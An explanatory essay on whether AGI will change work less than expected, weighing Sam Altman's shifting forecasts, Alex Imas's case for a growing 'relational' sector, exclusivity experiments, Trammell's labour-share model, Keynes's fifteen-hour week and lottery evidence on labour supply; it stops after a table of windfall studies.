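# Whether AGI will change work much less than expected: the argument from human drives and social institutions

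## What is claimed and how it can be measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the mental work people do at least as well as they can. Many who expect AGI also expect it to eliminate most paid work, since employers could use machines for work that now requires people. Others also expect AGI but doubt that it will change work nearly as much. They argue that people want things from other people, that people want to work, and that institutions change slowly.

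Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a Bloomberg session at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024 that AGI could come in the "reasonably close-ish future" but would "change the world much less than we all think", CNBC Africa reported. He also expected it to change jobs much less than people think. At another session that week, according to VentureBeat, he predicted that the world would "freak out for two weeks" when AGI arrived and that people would then go back to doing "human things".

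He gave most of his reasons on a separate panel, and the World Economic Forum's *Davos 2024* (2024) quotes them. Chess "has never been more popular than it is now", Altman said, even though commentators had predicted that nobody would bother to play or watch it after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He added that almost nobody watches two AIs play each other. When he finishes a book he loves, he looks up the author's life because he wants some connection to the person who wrote it. He also thought people would keep making "decisions about what should happen in the world", with better tools and at a higher level of abstraction.

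The panel's moderator, Fareed Zakaria, asked what people would still be best at. Part of Altman's answer was that people forgive each other's mistakes but not a computer's, so a taxi driver gets away with errors that a self-driving car would not. He also conceded that "it does feel different this time". Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce and also on the panel, suggested that a "digital moderator" might have Zakaria's job in a couple of years. Hetzner (2024), in *ChatGPT's creator Sam Altman was asked what humans would still do better than AI*, thought nobody on the panel had a convincing answer.

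Chess is the most useful of these examples because machines surpassed the best human player long ago and people still watch humans play. This is good evidence that interest in human performers can survive better machines, but much weaker evidence about how many people can make a living that way. The point about forgiveness looks less convincing, since it describes an attitude that may soften as a machine's record improves.

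### Altman before and after Davos

In December 2024, Altman guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people think and "matter much less" (*Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, 2024). He reached a similar conclusion in May 2026, when he told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference that he did not expect the "jobs apocalypse" some AI companies talk about. He based this partly on his own experience. He had let an AI answer his Slack messages and emails under the label "Sam's AI", but had gone back to writing some of the replies himself. He concluded that "we really do care about people", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026).

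Two months later, Altman said on a podcast that technology has always promised leisure but never delivered it at scale, and that he doesn't expect AI to change that. He predicted that even after superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), people will be "much busier" than they expected, and will complain about it but secretly be happy. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to…*, saw this as a bleak shift from the industry's older promise of free time.

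In August 2026 he gave the podcaster David Senra a different sort of reason. "The economy just has so much inertia", he said, explaining that people keep buying from the same company and doing what they did before. He had expected disruption soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, but it hadn't come. He compared this to Blockbuster, the video rental chain, whose customers kept turning up after Netflix began sending DVDs by post. He expected the transition to be "smoother and slower", which he welcomed, but said "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* points out that he never said how far off the timelines were, or which of OpenAI's forecasts he now thinks wrong.

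None of this comes from doubt about the technology. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in June that Altman expects AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030 (*Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, 2026).

His forecasts about jobs have changed much more. In October 2023, three months before Davos, he said AI would change work faster than earlier technological revolutions had. According to OODA Loop (2023), he said jobs might become unrecognisable to people employed today. He had also talked about job cuts across whole industries, according to Claims Journal. He told the Australian audience that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by 2026 than it had, and that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects.

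Only ten weeks earlier, in March 2026, Altman had sounded much gloomier. He said that capitalism has depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, and that the balance shifts if people in many jobs can't "outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs AI models. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also reports his warning of a "painful adjustment" over the next few years and his insistence that he is "not a long-term jobs doomer".

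Altman also has a large financial interest in how people receive his remarks. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, and Reuters had earlier reported that it might aim for a valuation of $1 trillion. Reassurance about jobs helps a company that faces worried voters and regulators, and CNBC Africa noted as early as January 2024 that his tone on AI's dangers had changed once regulators took an interest. But investors pay for large effects, which gives him an incentive to predict them too, so an admission that the whole industry was too ambitious on timelines probably deserves a little more weight than the reassurance. His remarks are useful for establishing what the claim is, but they are poor evidence that it is true.

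### Three arguments, and a weak and a strong claim

The remarks run together three arguments that could fail separately.

The argument from demand is that buyers value some things partly because a person made or did them, and better machines won't change that. In economists' formal version, spending shifts towards these things as people get richer.

*People want to work.* This argument is about the supply of labor. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman lays out bold vision for AGI*, Altman is counting on the human drive to find meaningful things to do, and he allows that the result may look less like work than today's jobs do. But wanting to work doesn't make anyone else pay for it. For example, a person who gardens all day is busy, and may well be happy, but earns no wage.

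*Institutions such as firms, laws and habits change slowly.* Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, made this case at Davos alongside Altman. He expected AGI "pretty soon" but thought companies would take "decades" to absorb it, partly because the models' size makes them hard to adopt.

A lasting preference for dealing with people is easily confused with a habit that will fade, as Altman's explanations of how he handles his messages show. In May 2026 he said he answered them himself because people care about dealing with people. In August he told Senra that he still pastes text between messaging apps and scrolls for the least painful email to open, although OpenAI's agent Codex could do this for him. This time he attributed it to something "encoded" in his mind about what work is. If the May explanation is right, he will still be writing his own replies in twenty years, but if the August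 one is right, he will eventually give up the habit, as Blockbuster's customers gave up renting videos from its stores.

That difference separates a weak version of the overall claim from a strong one. The weak claim is that changes in work lag behind what machines can do. The strong claim is that paid work stays central to people's lives and to the economy even when machines can do everything people can. Someone can hold the weak claim and still expect nearly all jobs to be gone by 2060. Slow institutions on their own support only the weak claim, unless some institution, such as a law that reserves certain jobs for people, is permanent. The strong claim depends on buyers continuing to want work done by people. So when forecasters find that AI has eliminated fewer jobs than they expected by now, that is evidence for the weak claim but little evidence for the strong one. Altman shifts between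 the two claims. His phrase "smoother and slower" expresses the weak claim, while his prediction about a busy world after superintelligence expresses the strong one.

Much also depends on how demanding the definition of AGI is. OpenAI's charter defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", and it would be very surprising if such a system barely changed jobs. At Davos, though, Altman said he didn't think anybody agreed any more on what AGI means. If the term comes to include systems only slightly better than a good chatbot, AGI will matter less than people expected, but only because the definition has weakened. The definition at the start of this section, mental work done at least as well as people do it, avoids that problem. Some authors also include physical work, which is a harder test because it requires capable robots.

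### What "changing work" can mean

A job is made up of separate tasks, and automation usually takes over some of them before it replaces the whole job. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says A.I. tools are ‘very good at doing tasks’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Altman drew this distinction in June 2023, when he called AI tools good at tasks and bad at whole jobs. The content of a job can therefore change a great deal while the number of people who hold it stays the same.

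When people ask whether AI will change work, they have five outcomes in mind: the content of work, employment (how many people have paid jobs), hours, wages and the labour share. The labour share is the part of an economy's income that workers receive as pay. The rest goes to the owners of capital, meaning things people make and then use to produce goods and services, such as machines, buildings, software and data centres.

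These outcomes can move in opposite directions. Take a small economy with 100 workers and a total income of $10 million. AI then doubles the income, while prices stay where they were. Here are two ways it could go:

| | Before AI | After AI, everyone keeps a job | After AI, a fifth lose their jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Pay per worker | $60,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| Total pay | $6 million | $8 million | $8 million |
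| Income of capital owners | $4 million | $12 million | $12 million |
| Labour share | 60% | 40% | 40% |

In the middle column, every worker's pay rises by a third, but the labour share falls from 60% to 40% because income per worker doubles. The labour share is pay per worker divided by income per worker, so it falls whenever income per worker grows faster than pay. Workers are better off than before, but capital owners' income triples, which may also give them more say in how the society runs.

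In the right-hand column, the labour share is the same and the average wage is higher, but twenty people are much worse off. The average excludes anyone who no longer earns a wage, so a comparison based only on wages would rank that column first.

Altman's statements contradict each other less than they seem to once they are sorted by outcome. "No jobs apocalypse" is about employment, and the remark about being busier is about hours. His comment about outworking a GPU concerns the labour share, which can fall even when everyone has a job. His prediction of unrecognisable jobs is about the content of work. The Davos claim is inconsistent as a claim about content, because he also said there that same week that everyone's job would come to look more like his own, which he described as working out what to do and coordinating other people to do it. That would be an enormous change for most employees,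 so the Davos claim is best read as one about employment and hours.

### What people expected, and what AI can do now

The claim that work will change "less than expected" can only be tested against a specific expectation. The best known is from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

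Amodei specified a quantity, a group of workers and a deadline, which most forecasters don't. He was talking only about entry-level office jobs, but ITPro's *‘The jobs picture is likely to be very different than we thought’* retells the forecast as nearly half of all white-collar roles, a far bigger claim. He was also counting the jobs that disappear without subtracting any new ones. Altman usually replies by pointing to the new jobs. "We always find new jobs", he said in a podcast interview in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In December he granted that the changeover "may be pretty fast" but hoped it would end in "much better jobs" (Fortune, 2025). Both men could therefore turn out to be right. Amodei also said only that the losses "could" happen, and he sells the technology he was describing.

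The weak claim is about a gap between what AI can do and what happens to work, so testing it also requires a measure of capability. Exam-style benchmarks are a poor guide to this. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 240 projects drawn from paid work in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Most are past jobs that the researchers bought from freelancers on Upwork. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and the input files, and three human evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

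In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%, completing $1,720 worth of work out of a possible $143,991. Many of the failures were crude, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%.

Less than a year later the best score was 15.8%, for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Some of that gain came from a better set-up. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes giving agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticises the work until the first one fixes it. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, not very far below the median human price. The Center also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, but the judge passed 17.9% of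 the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the human evaluators had passed 6.25%.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's automation rate as 41.3%, about sixteen times the best score thirteen months earlier. The same list gives 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 21.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

AI still fails most of these projects, but its abilities are uneven. The model that fails nearly six in ten freelance jobs also produced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety found that projects that had taken people longer were no harder for the models. The models took minutes to do coding that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe a piece of music, which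 a skilled professional can do quickly. Because AI has no single level of capability for changes in work to lag behind, a fair test of the weak claim has to go occupation by occupation.

Mazeika and colleagues also deliberately excluded from the index physical work, projects that involve dealing with the client, such as tutoring, and jobs that depend on a team, such as project management. In the remaining work, the buyer wants a file and has little reason to care who made it. A score of 100% would therefore be very bad for freelance animators, but it would barely weaken the argument that people want to deal with other people.

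An AI that could do all of today's remote work would weaken the argument that new jobs always appear, because it would probably have the general skills to learn those jobs too. Mazeika and colleagues contrast this with the electronic calculator, which put human calculators out of work but couldn't do the jobs they took next. If Mazeika and colleagues are right, new kinds of work will only help people where the buyer specifically wants a person to do it.

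## The case that people will keep paying for people

The economist Alex Imas argues in the 2026 essay *What will be scarce?* that buyers who specifically want a person will become more common as AI improves.

Imas assumes that automation can reproduce human production, which he calls "a big if". AI then makes commodities cheap, which he defines as products whose value doesn't depend on who made them, such as phones and tables. The same pay buys more, so real incomes rise. As people get richer, they shift their spending towards goods with a high income elasticity, meaning goods on which spending grows faster than income. Imas argues that many of these are human-intrinsic goods, such as concerts, whose value depends partly on a person having provided them. He calls the part of the economy that sells them the relational sector and expects it to take a growing share of spending and jobs.

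A long historical record supports the claim that richer people buy different things, but the claim that what they want is other people depends on psychology, where there is much less evidence.

In a 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced Imas as a professor at the University of Chicago and Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind. So Imas, like Altman, works at a company that benefits when people are reassured about jobs. But readers can check much of his evidence, and some of it is weaker than his essay suggests.

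### What happened to farm workers

In 1900 about 40% of American workers farmed. Fewer than 2% do now, yet Americans eat more. Machines made farmers far more productive and food became cheap, but people can only eat so much. They spent the savings on other things, so workers moved into factories and later into services. Economists call this long-run movement of spending and jobs between sectors structural change. A sector that automates quickly can shrink as a share of the economy even though it produces more than ever.

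Part of the explanation is Baumol's cost disease. Suppose a factory worker and a barber both earn $20 an hour, and the barber gives two haircuts an hour at $10 each. New machines double what the factory worker produces, and factory pay rises to $40. The barber still gives two haircuts an hour, but nobody will stay a barber for $20 when the factory pays twice as much, so the price of a haircut rises to $20. Factory goods cost the same as before. If people buy even slightly more haircuts than before, haircuts take a larger share of their spending, although barbers are no more productive.

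The other part is the income effect: people who have become richer want different things, even if relative prices stay the same. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, built a model that contains both forces. For services (s) and manufacturing (m), it implies that

E_s / E_m = A × (p_s / p_m)^(1 − σ) × R^((1 − σ)(ε_s − ε_m))

Here E is spending on a sector, p is its price, R is a measure of living standards and A is a constant. σ measures how readily people swap one sector's products for the other's. If σ is below one, people don't swap readily, so services' share of spending rises when they become relatively expensive, which is the cost disease. The last term is the income effect. If ε is larger for services than for manufacturing, services' share of spending also rises as people get richer, even when all prices move together.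 This effect can continue indefinitely here, whereas many older models assumed that it faded as countries became rich.

Comin and his colleagues fitted the model to postwar data from 39 countries, including Ghana, Taiwan and the United States, and checked it against household surveys from the US and India. Income elasticity was highest for services and lowest for farm products, and the pattern was similar across household income levels. In the model's predictions, income effects accounted for over 73% of the movement of jobs between sectors within countries. Imas, who cites the version published in 2021, gives the figure as over 75% and describes it as a share of the observed shifts, which is a slightly stronger claim than a share of the predicted ones. Comin and his colleagues point out that Timo Boppart, using US data and a different model, had instead found the two forces about equally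 important.

Even the lower estimate makes the income effect large. But "services" includes phone contracts and bank transfers as well as nursing, which is a problem for Imas's argument. Richer people bought more services, and for most of the period those services needed people because no machine could do the work. The data therefore don't show whether buyers wanted a person or only wanted the job done.

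### Where people already pay for a person

Imas finds more direct evidence for his claim in what rich households buy. In the 2022 US consumer spending survey, the top fifth of households by income spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth. The ratio was much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education. He also cites Joachim Hubmer's finding that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. Imas thinks the relational sector is far bigger than the arts. He includes education, care, hospitality, therapy and various local services, which together employ nearly 50 million people in the US.

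That total probably overstates the demand for human workers specifically. Parents pay for a tutor mainly so that their child will pass an exam. Some would pay extra for a human tutor even if software got the same result, but the 50 million includes everyone who works in these fields, whether or not their customers would pay extra for a person.

Imas opens his essay with Starbucks, which sells a highly standardised product and has long had the technology to make it with fewer workers. The company automated more of its coffee-making and cut staff, then decided this had been a mistake. It began hiring more baristas per store and rolled back automation. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and "the return of great seats" with persuading customers to stay longer.

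Starbucks misjudged what its customers were paying for. The machines it tried could do little besides make coffee, so its reversal shows that customers valued something more than coffee. But a ceramic cup and a comfortable chair have nothing to do with people, and a café full of robots could offer both. The reversal also doesn't show what customers would do if a machine could chat with them and remember their names.

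In the interview with Patel, Imas said that ballerinas and other performers are the wrong examples to think about, and he used doctors instead. Much of a doctor's work is tasks such as filling in insurance forms and calling pharmaceutical companies, which a machine could take over without patients minding. Patients might still pay more for a human doctor to deliver the diagnosis and offer support, and if they would, Imas counts that part of the job as relational. This makes his claim more plausible, since a job can survive on one task, but it also makes it harder to estimate how many jobs would remain. A doctor who only has to talk to patients can see many more of them in a day, so fewer doctors may be enough unless patients want much longer conversations.

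### Wanting what other people can't have

Spending on relational goods could also level off, as spending on food did. Imas thinks it won't soon, because much of what people want from these goods is to be ahead of others. That desire is satisfied more slowly than hunger, if at all, since other people are trying to get ahead too. He takes the idea mainly from the literary scholar René Girard, who held that people want things because others want them, and he finds earlier versions in Hobbes and Rousseau.

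Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, turned this idea into a model and tested it. In the model, a buyer's bid is

bid = v + α × G

where v is what the object is worth to the buyer for its own sake. G is the amount by which the keenest excluded person is expected to want it more than the buyer does, or zero if nobody does. The number α measures how much the buyer enjoys having what that person can't get. Suppose you would pay $3 for a shirt and you expect the keenest excluded person to value it at $5. With α at 0.5, you bid $4.

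In the first experiment, 118 people from a university pool sat in groups of four, six or eight and could bid for a custom T-shirt out of $15 they had earned. The experimenter drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid more bought a shirt at that price, which gave everyone a reason to bid what the shirt was worth to them. In one condition, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar between one and three people, who handed back their bid sheets. When some people were barred, the median bid was $5 instead of $2.50, and the mean was nearly 50% higher.

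Willingness to pay roughly doubled in the T-shirt experiment, in which the exclusion happened in front of everyone. In his essay, Imas reports the doubling but says the participants were anonymous and so were not signalling their status. Imas and Madarász accept that the public setting may have enlarged the effect, so they ran two further experiments anonymously online.

In one of them, 100 people each named the most they would pay for an art print if everybody could buy one, and the most they would pay if only 60 people chosen at random could. The median rose from $4 to $6, a 50% increase, although Imas's essay says willingness to pay nearly doubled here as well.

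The other online experiment, with 446 bidders, tests the theory more directly. Each bidder was in a group with three other people, and one, two or all three of them might lose the chance to buy, depending on coin flips. Some bidders knew that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did. Their average bid was $3.67 when one person might miss out, and 68 cents higher when three might. Bidders who knew that the others wanted it less did not raise their bids. As the theory predicts, people were paying for other people's disappointment, but the effect was modest, and only 51% of the bidders who knew the others wanted the print at least as much showed it. A fifth bid less when more people might miss out.

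None of this involved AI. A company can also make machine-made goods exclusive by selling few of them. The paper's own example is the streetwear brand Supreme, which sells fairly standard clothes in limited runs at large markups. So Imas also needs evidence that exclusivity works less well for things made by machines.

Imas finds it in newer work with Graelin Mandel, which he describes in the essay. People bid on physical art prints that were described as involving different amounts of AI. Exclusivity, meaning a single copy instead of many, added 44% to the value of human-made work and 21% to the value of AI-generated work. Imas thinks the difference arises because people see anything made with AI as endlessly reproducible, whatever the seller says about the number of copies.

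He gave Patel a different account, in which the human-made print lost a lot of its value when there were 500 copies but there was "no difference" for the AI-made print. The written figures show a 21% effect for the AI-made print. In both accounts, exclusivity adds more value to human work, but the written figures are safer to use, since people tend to simplify when they talk. They are also less favourable to his argument, because if AI-made goods keep nearly half of the exclusivity effect, a luxury company could build a good business on them without employing many people.

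Exclusivity has another drawback as a source of jobs. When a print sells for more because it is the only one, the artist earns more, but nobody else gets work. Personal services are more promising. A nurse who is sitting with one patient can't sit with another, so her time is exclusive, and more patients require more nurses. But these experiments used T-shirts and prints, so they are weak evidence about nurses and teachers, who make up much more of the workforce that Imas has in mind.

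### Do people pay more for human work?

People say they prefer human work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) summarises many experiments that showed people the same work with different labels. Participants liked paintings less when they were labelled as AI-made, and rated them less beautiful, less profound and worth less. Some did so even though they said they couldn't tell the human and AI works apart. Researchers have found similar effects for music and the credibility of news headlines. The usual explanations are that people value the effort behind a work and its connection to a maker with a mind.

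But a person loses nothing by giving a low rating. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, asked 654 people to assess a short story labeled as written by a human or by AI, then measured how much money and work they would give to finish reading it. The AI label lowered their opinion of the story but did not change how long they spent reading or how much they would pay or work to finish it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing over AI writing.

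That result is awkward for Imas, whose argument is about spending. It also seems to conflict with his own experiments, in which, he told Patel, people bidding real money valued the human-made print much more highly. The results may differ because people keep a print they buy, whereas a story is used up once they have read it. If people pay extra mainly to own a human-made object or to be in the room with a person, live musicians and therapists have better prospects than novelists and journalists.

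Much future work will combine human and AI effort, and the premium for human work may shrink when it does. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people valued art less when it carried an AI label, even if the AI had only assisted a human artist. They gave the artist more credit for the joint work if they had first considered art made by AI alone. More art made entirely by AI might therefore help artists who use AI, because buyers could compare their work with it.

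In the earlier essay *Someday we will all be artists*, Imas expects artists to absorb AI as they absorbed the camera. After photography reached the public in 1839, many portrait painters lost their livelihoods because clients could get cheaper likenesses elsewhere. Painters turned to what cameras couldn't do, beginning with Impressionism, and Imas believes that more people now make a living as artists, broadly defined, than ever before. This is fair evidence that demand for human expression can survive when a machine takes over the technical part, though it would have been little comfort to the portrait painters who lost their work.

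### How a mild preference could come to dominate spending

The preference for people may not need to be strong. Philip Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch, shows why with a small formula in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He writes a person's wellbeing as

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person, L is the quantity of human labour, and e is about 2.718. Each bracket starts at zero and rises towards one without reaching it. Machine-made goods can therefore add at most 10 units of wellbeing, and human labour at most 1. People in this world can live very well without any human labour.

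Machines can multiply without limit, while there is at most one worker per person. So fix L at 1 and let K grow. What happens to the labour share depends on prices. Prices follow the value of one more unit of each good, because buyers who could get more wellbeing per dollar elsewhere would switch. One more unit of machine-made goods is worth 10e^(−K), and one more unit of labour is worth e^(−1), or about 0.37. Multiplying each value by the quantity gives the spending on each:

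| Machine-made goods (K) | Value of one more unit | Spending on machine-made goods | Spending on labour | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.79 | 1.95 | 0.37 | 16% |
| 1 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 2.71 | 0.37 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 | 0.37 | 99% |

Between K = 5 and K = 10, the quantity of machine-made goods doubles, but the value of one more unit falls to about 1/148 of what it was, so total spending on them collapses. Workers end up with nearly all the income, even though they do the same work as before and people like it no better. At K = 10, labour provides only about 6% of people's wellbeing but receives 99% of their spending. Similarly, water matters far more to people than diamonds do, but it is so plentiful that another litre is worth very little.

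In the first rows of the table, up to K = 1, the labour share falls from 16% to 9% before it recovers, because the output of machine-made goods grows faster than their price falls. A falling labour share in the early years of AI would therefore fit this model, but we couldn't infer from it whether a recovery was coming.

Human labour is also a luxury in this model, which connects the model to Imas's point about income. At the prices that prevail when K = 5, someone with less than about 38% of the average budget buys no human labour. The average person spends 52% of their budget on it, and someone with twice the average budget spends 68%.

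In standard economic models of full automation, workers' share of income falls towards zero. Forethought's essay attributes this partly to the models treating everything people buy as a single product, so consumers can't tire of machine-made goods while still wanting goods and services provided by people. In Trammell's model, machines can build more machines without human help, and this favours workers because machine-made goods become plentiful sooner.

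The result depends on the ceiling in the first bracket, and any other curve that flattens towards a ceiling gives the same outcome. Suppose instead that wellbeing from machine-made goods grew with the logarithm of K, which has no ceiling. Each doubling of K would then halve the value of one more unit, spending on machine-made goods would stay constant, and the labour share would never rise. Trammell himself expects the labour share to fall in the long run, partly because new machine-made goods will keep raising the ceiling.

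### When people think a person ought to do it

People often care about how something happens as well as the result, and this creates some demand for people that has little to do with status or with being tired of machine-made goods. Chess fans want to see what a human mind can do. A dying patient may want company from someone who can feel something about their death, which a machine that only recognises distress can't offer, however well it responds.

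Many people also believe, on moral grounds, that a human ought to decide whether a defendant goes to prison or whether a weapon fires, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. How long such a belief lasts depends on the reason behind it. Someone who thinks that only a person can be held responsible for a prison sentence has no reason to change their mind when the machine improves. But someone who prefers human judges because they explain their decisions better will have to reconsider once machines explain theirs better. Most people probably hold some mixture of the two views, which would weaken if machines became sufficiently better than humans at making these decisions.

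People's preference for human work may not last. Few patients would insist on a human diagnosis however much less accurate it was, and audiences might even come to admire a piece of music because a machine wrote it. Moral objections may last longer than tastes, but they protect particular decisions more than large numbers of jobs. If the law only requires a human judge to approve each criminal sentence, one judge could approve a great many drafted by a machine.

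Even if nobody cared whether a person or a machine did the work, people might still have something to do. Machines that are better than people at everything will be better by a wider margin at some tasks than at others. As long as there are too few machines to do everything, it makes sense to use them where their lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which also makes trade worthwhile for a country that is less productive than its neighbours at everything. It doesn't guarantee that the tasks left to people will pay enough to live on.

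### How much Imas claims

In the essay, Imas says that the labour share "may well shrink" as automation advances, and he claims only that it won't shrink to zero. He predicts where spending and jobs will go once commodities are cheap, and the relational sector can gain both even if the labour share falls. He defends a moderate form of the strong claim, that paid work will remain a substantial part of the economy, though perhaps a smaller part than today.

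He also limits the argument mainly to rich countries. Many poorer economies grew by making commodities for rich customers. Cheap automated production threatens that income before these countries have many wealthy customers of their own for human services.

He acknowledged to Patel that economists don't know how demand for most goods responds to income and prices, and that no dataset shows which jobs are relational. He wants researchers to ask people what they would pay for a service that machines provide entirely, and what they would pay if a person did one of the tasks. If the difference is small, or exists in only a few occupations, he said, "this story doesn't work anymore".

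The most serious limit concerns who has the money. Cheap goods raise real incomes only for people who still have an income. When farm work disappeared, workers who moved to factories spent their new wages on other people's products. Imas acknowledges that with advanced AI, people who lose their jobs might be unable to buy anything, while the owners of capital already have all the commodities they want, so total demand could collapse. He thinks the desire for status and exclusivity makes this less likely, because owners will keep spending on things that only people can provide. That may well keep demand from collapsing, but it would also leave most workers dependent on what a few very rich customers want, unless governments tax the income from the machines and share it widely enough that many more people can afford human work.

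## The case that people will keep wanting to work

A café that sells human service needs both customers who prefer to be served by a person and people willing to work as baristas. If machines made everyone rich, many people might stop working.

People who think we will keep wanting to work point to two motives. One is money, since people want more as they get richer and so always find another hour's pay worth having. The other is the work itself, which provides status, companionship, a structure for the day and a sense of purpose. The difference matters most if machines push wages down, because someone who works for the money will leave a job that pays next to nothing, while someone who works for the companionship may stay.

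### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes suggested that a fifteen-hour week might be enough in a hundred years' time.

He reasoned that if the stock of capital grew by 2% a year, it would be about seven and a half times as large after a century, and technical efficiency was improving as well. He predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high by 2030. He thought this might solve what he called the economic problem, the struggle for subsistence, if there were no major wars or large rise in population.

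Keynes answered the objection that people always want more by dividing needs into two classes. We feel absolute needs whatever other people have, and we feel relative needs only because satisfying them lifts us above others. He granted that relative needs may be insatiable, but he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon and then turn their energies to "non-economic purposes".

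Keynes didn't think people would have to work fifteen hours a week. He thought the "old Adam" in us would need some work to be contented, and he wanted to share out whatever work remained in shifts of three hours a day, which he wrote would be enough for most of us. He accepted that people want more than they have and that they want to work, but he thought both desires would be fairly easy to satisfy.

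*Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (Friedman, 2015) separates Keynes's prediction about productivity in 2030 from his prediction about the working week. With four years to go, the productivity prediction looks likely to come true, since US output per person, adjusted for inflation, is about eight times what it was in 1930. But his prediction about the working week looks almost certain to fail. The average American worker put in roughly 2,300 hours a year in the late 1920s, or 44 a week, and still works about 1,800 today, or 35 a week. Even Germans, who work less, put in 30 to 32 hours a week (Tyler Cowen, *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, 2026).

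Americans now produce about eight times as much per person as they did in 1930, working 1,800 hours a year each. If they had been content with the average living standard of 1930, they could work an eighth of those hours, which is 225 hours a year or a little over four hours a week. A fifteen-hour week, or 780 hours a year, would give them about three and a half times the 1930 standard. The growth that Keynes foresaw could therefore allow eight times the income or a very short week, but not both.

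The four-hour figure is a little misleading because it is based on dividing output evenly, and someone on low pay would need to work much longer. People also can't really buy a 1930 standard of living today. Landlords mostly can't let homes without indoor plumbing, and few parents would give up antibiotics to save money.

Keynes may have been wrong because absolute needs grew as well as relative ones. In 1930 nobody needed antibiotics, because doctors couldn't yet prescribe them. Keynes had partly expected relative needs to grow, and the bidding experiments on exclusivity described earlier are consistent with that growth.

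Growth also made free time more expensive. If someone's hourly wage rises from $10 to $80, an afternoon off costs $320 in lost pay instead of $40. They can afford more afternoons off, but they also have more reason to work.

Cowen points out that much of the leisure Keynes predicted did arrive, but at the end of life. People live longer, stay healthy for longer and retire earlier. Forty years of work at 1,800 hours a year, spread over an adult life from 20 to 85, averages about 21 hours a week. By that measure, Keynes's prediction was much less wrong than it looks.

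Unequal growth probably explains some of the rest, because people whose pay rose slowly never got the choice Keynes imagined. It can't explain everything, since many lawyers and consultants work very long weeks even though they could live well on half their pay. Perhaps they like the work, or their employers don't offer shorter weeks.

These explanations have different implications for AI. Over the last century wages rose along with wealth, so people could afford more time off but gave up more pay for each hour of it. AI might instead make people richer through dividends or government payments while their wages stagnate or fall. They could then afford more time off without giving up more pay for each hour, so the long hours of the past would be a poor guide to how much people will work.

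### What people do with a windfall

A lottery prize makes someone richer without changing their wage, so it is a better guide to that situation than economic history.

*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) tracked the earnings of about 200,000 Swedish lottery players aged 21 to 64 for up to ten years after the draw. It compared only players whose prizes differed by luck, such as those with the same number of tickets in the same draw. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used US tax records for 90,731 working-age people who won at least $30,000 in state lotteries, comparing winners with people who won in later years.

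Lottery players may differ from other people. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that avoids this problem. The OpenResearch study enrolled 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 of them, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month with no conditions, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment raised average household income by about 40%.

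| | Cesarini and colleagues | Golosov and colleagues | Vivalt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra money | 1 million kronor (about $140,000) | $100,000 | $1,000 a month for three years |
| Yearly earnings | Down 5.5% | Down about $2,300 | Down about $1,800, or 5.4% (all income except the payments) |
| Hours per week | Down 1.3 | Not in the tax records | Down 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Share of people in work | Down 2.0 points | Down 3.7 points | Down 4.1 points |

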